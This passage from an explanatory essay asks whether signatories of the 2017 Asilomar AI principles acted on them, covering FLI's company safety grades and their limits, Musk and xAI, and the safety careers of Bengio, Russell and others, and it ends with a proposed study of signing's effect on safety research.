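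FLI has an interest in this judgement. It wrote the principles that several of these company heads signed, and it now campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, which some of their companies are trying to build. It also chose the indicators, the evidence and the panel. Two of the seven reviewers have also taken public positions. Russell signed the principles and all the later statements in the previous comparison, and David Krueger initiated the 2023 statement on extinction. Because FLI keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders cannot check whether the reviewers closest to its campaigns marked more harshly than the others.

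Two facts give the results some credibility. xAI received an F even though Musk had paid for FLI's first research programme and signed its pause letter, so his past support evidently didn't get the company a good grade. The index also ranks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google above Meta, as Wang and colleagues had done. However, both teams relied heavily on what companies publish, and ten of FLI's 37 indicators concern information sharing, so they partly measured openness. The grades on existential safety depend most on the reviewers' opinions. Findings such as the weakened promises to pause are more reliable, because anyone can compare a company's old policy with its new one.

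Musk is the clearest case of a signatory whose company's conduct doesn't match what he signed. He endorsed the principles in 2017 and a six-month pause in March 2023, then announced xAI that July. Three years later, FLI's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

### What academic signatories did

University researchers can change their own work without a board's approval, so their conduct is easier to connect with their beliefs. Yoshua Bengio changed direction more than any other well-known academic signatory. In 2017 he was known for deep learning, the method behind modern AI, and his comment on the principles was about shared prosperity. By 2026 most of his public work concerned the risks of AI itself. He chairs the report series that governments commissioned at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report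 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts and had an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU. In 2025 Bengio also founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI designed to understand the world without pursuing goals of its own.

Bengio says he changed his mind in the months after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, almost six years after he signed the principles. He realised then that AI might match human abilities much sooner than he had expected. By his own account, the technology's capabilities prompted the change, though having already discussed the danger at Asilomar may have made it easier for him to take seriously.

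Russell's concern about AI, by contrast, predated the principles. In 2014 he published a warning about superintelligent machines with Hawking, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which he still directs. It studies how to build systems that serve human preferences even when people can't state them exactly. His research since 2017 closely fits principle 10, on value alignment, but he was already doing this work when he signed.

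Anca Dragan was one of the centre's lead researchers by January 2017, when she told the Future of Life Institute that robots would "just try to optimize whatever we tell them to do". She later took charge of safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. Roman Yampolskiy had also worked on AI safety before the conference. These careers make it plausible that the principles attracted people already interested in safety, and they provide little evidence that signing led anyone to become interested in it.

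Nobody appears to have published a study of whether signing led researchers to do more safety work. A researcher could match each academic on FLI's list with a non-signatory of similar age, field and reputation, and count both groups' safety papers before and after 2017. If, for example, the share of papers on safety rose from 10 to 25 per cent among signatories and from 5 to 15 per cent among the others, signing could account for at most 5 percentage points of the signatories' increase, because the whole field was doing more safety work.

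Even that estimate would probably be too high. FLI had funded 25 of the attendees before the conference, and researchers with safety grants publish safety papers whether or not they sign the principles. The study would have to leave those people out or compare them with grant holders who did not sign. It would also need the date of each signature, since a signature from 2022 could not have influenced work done in 2018.
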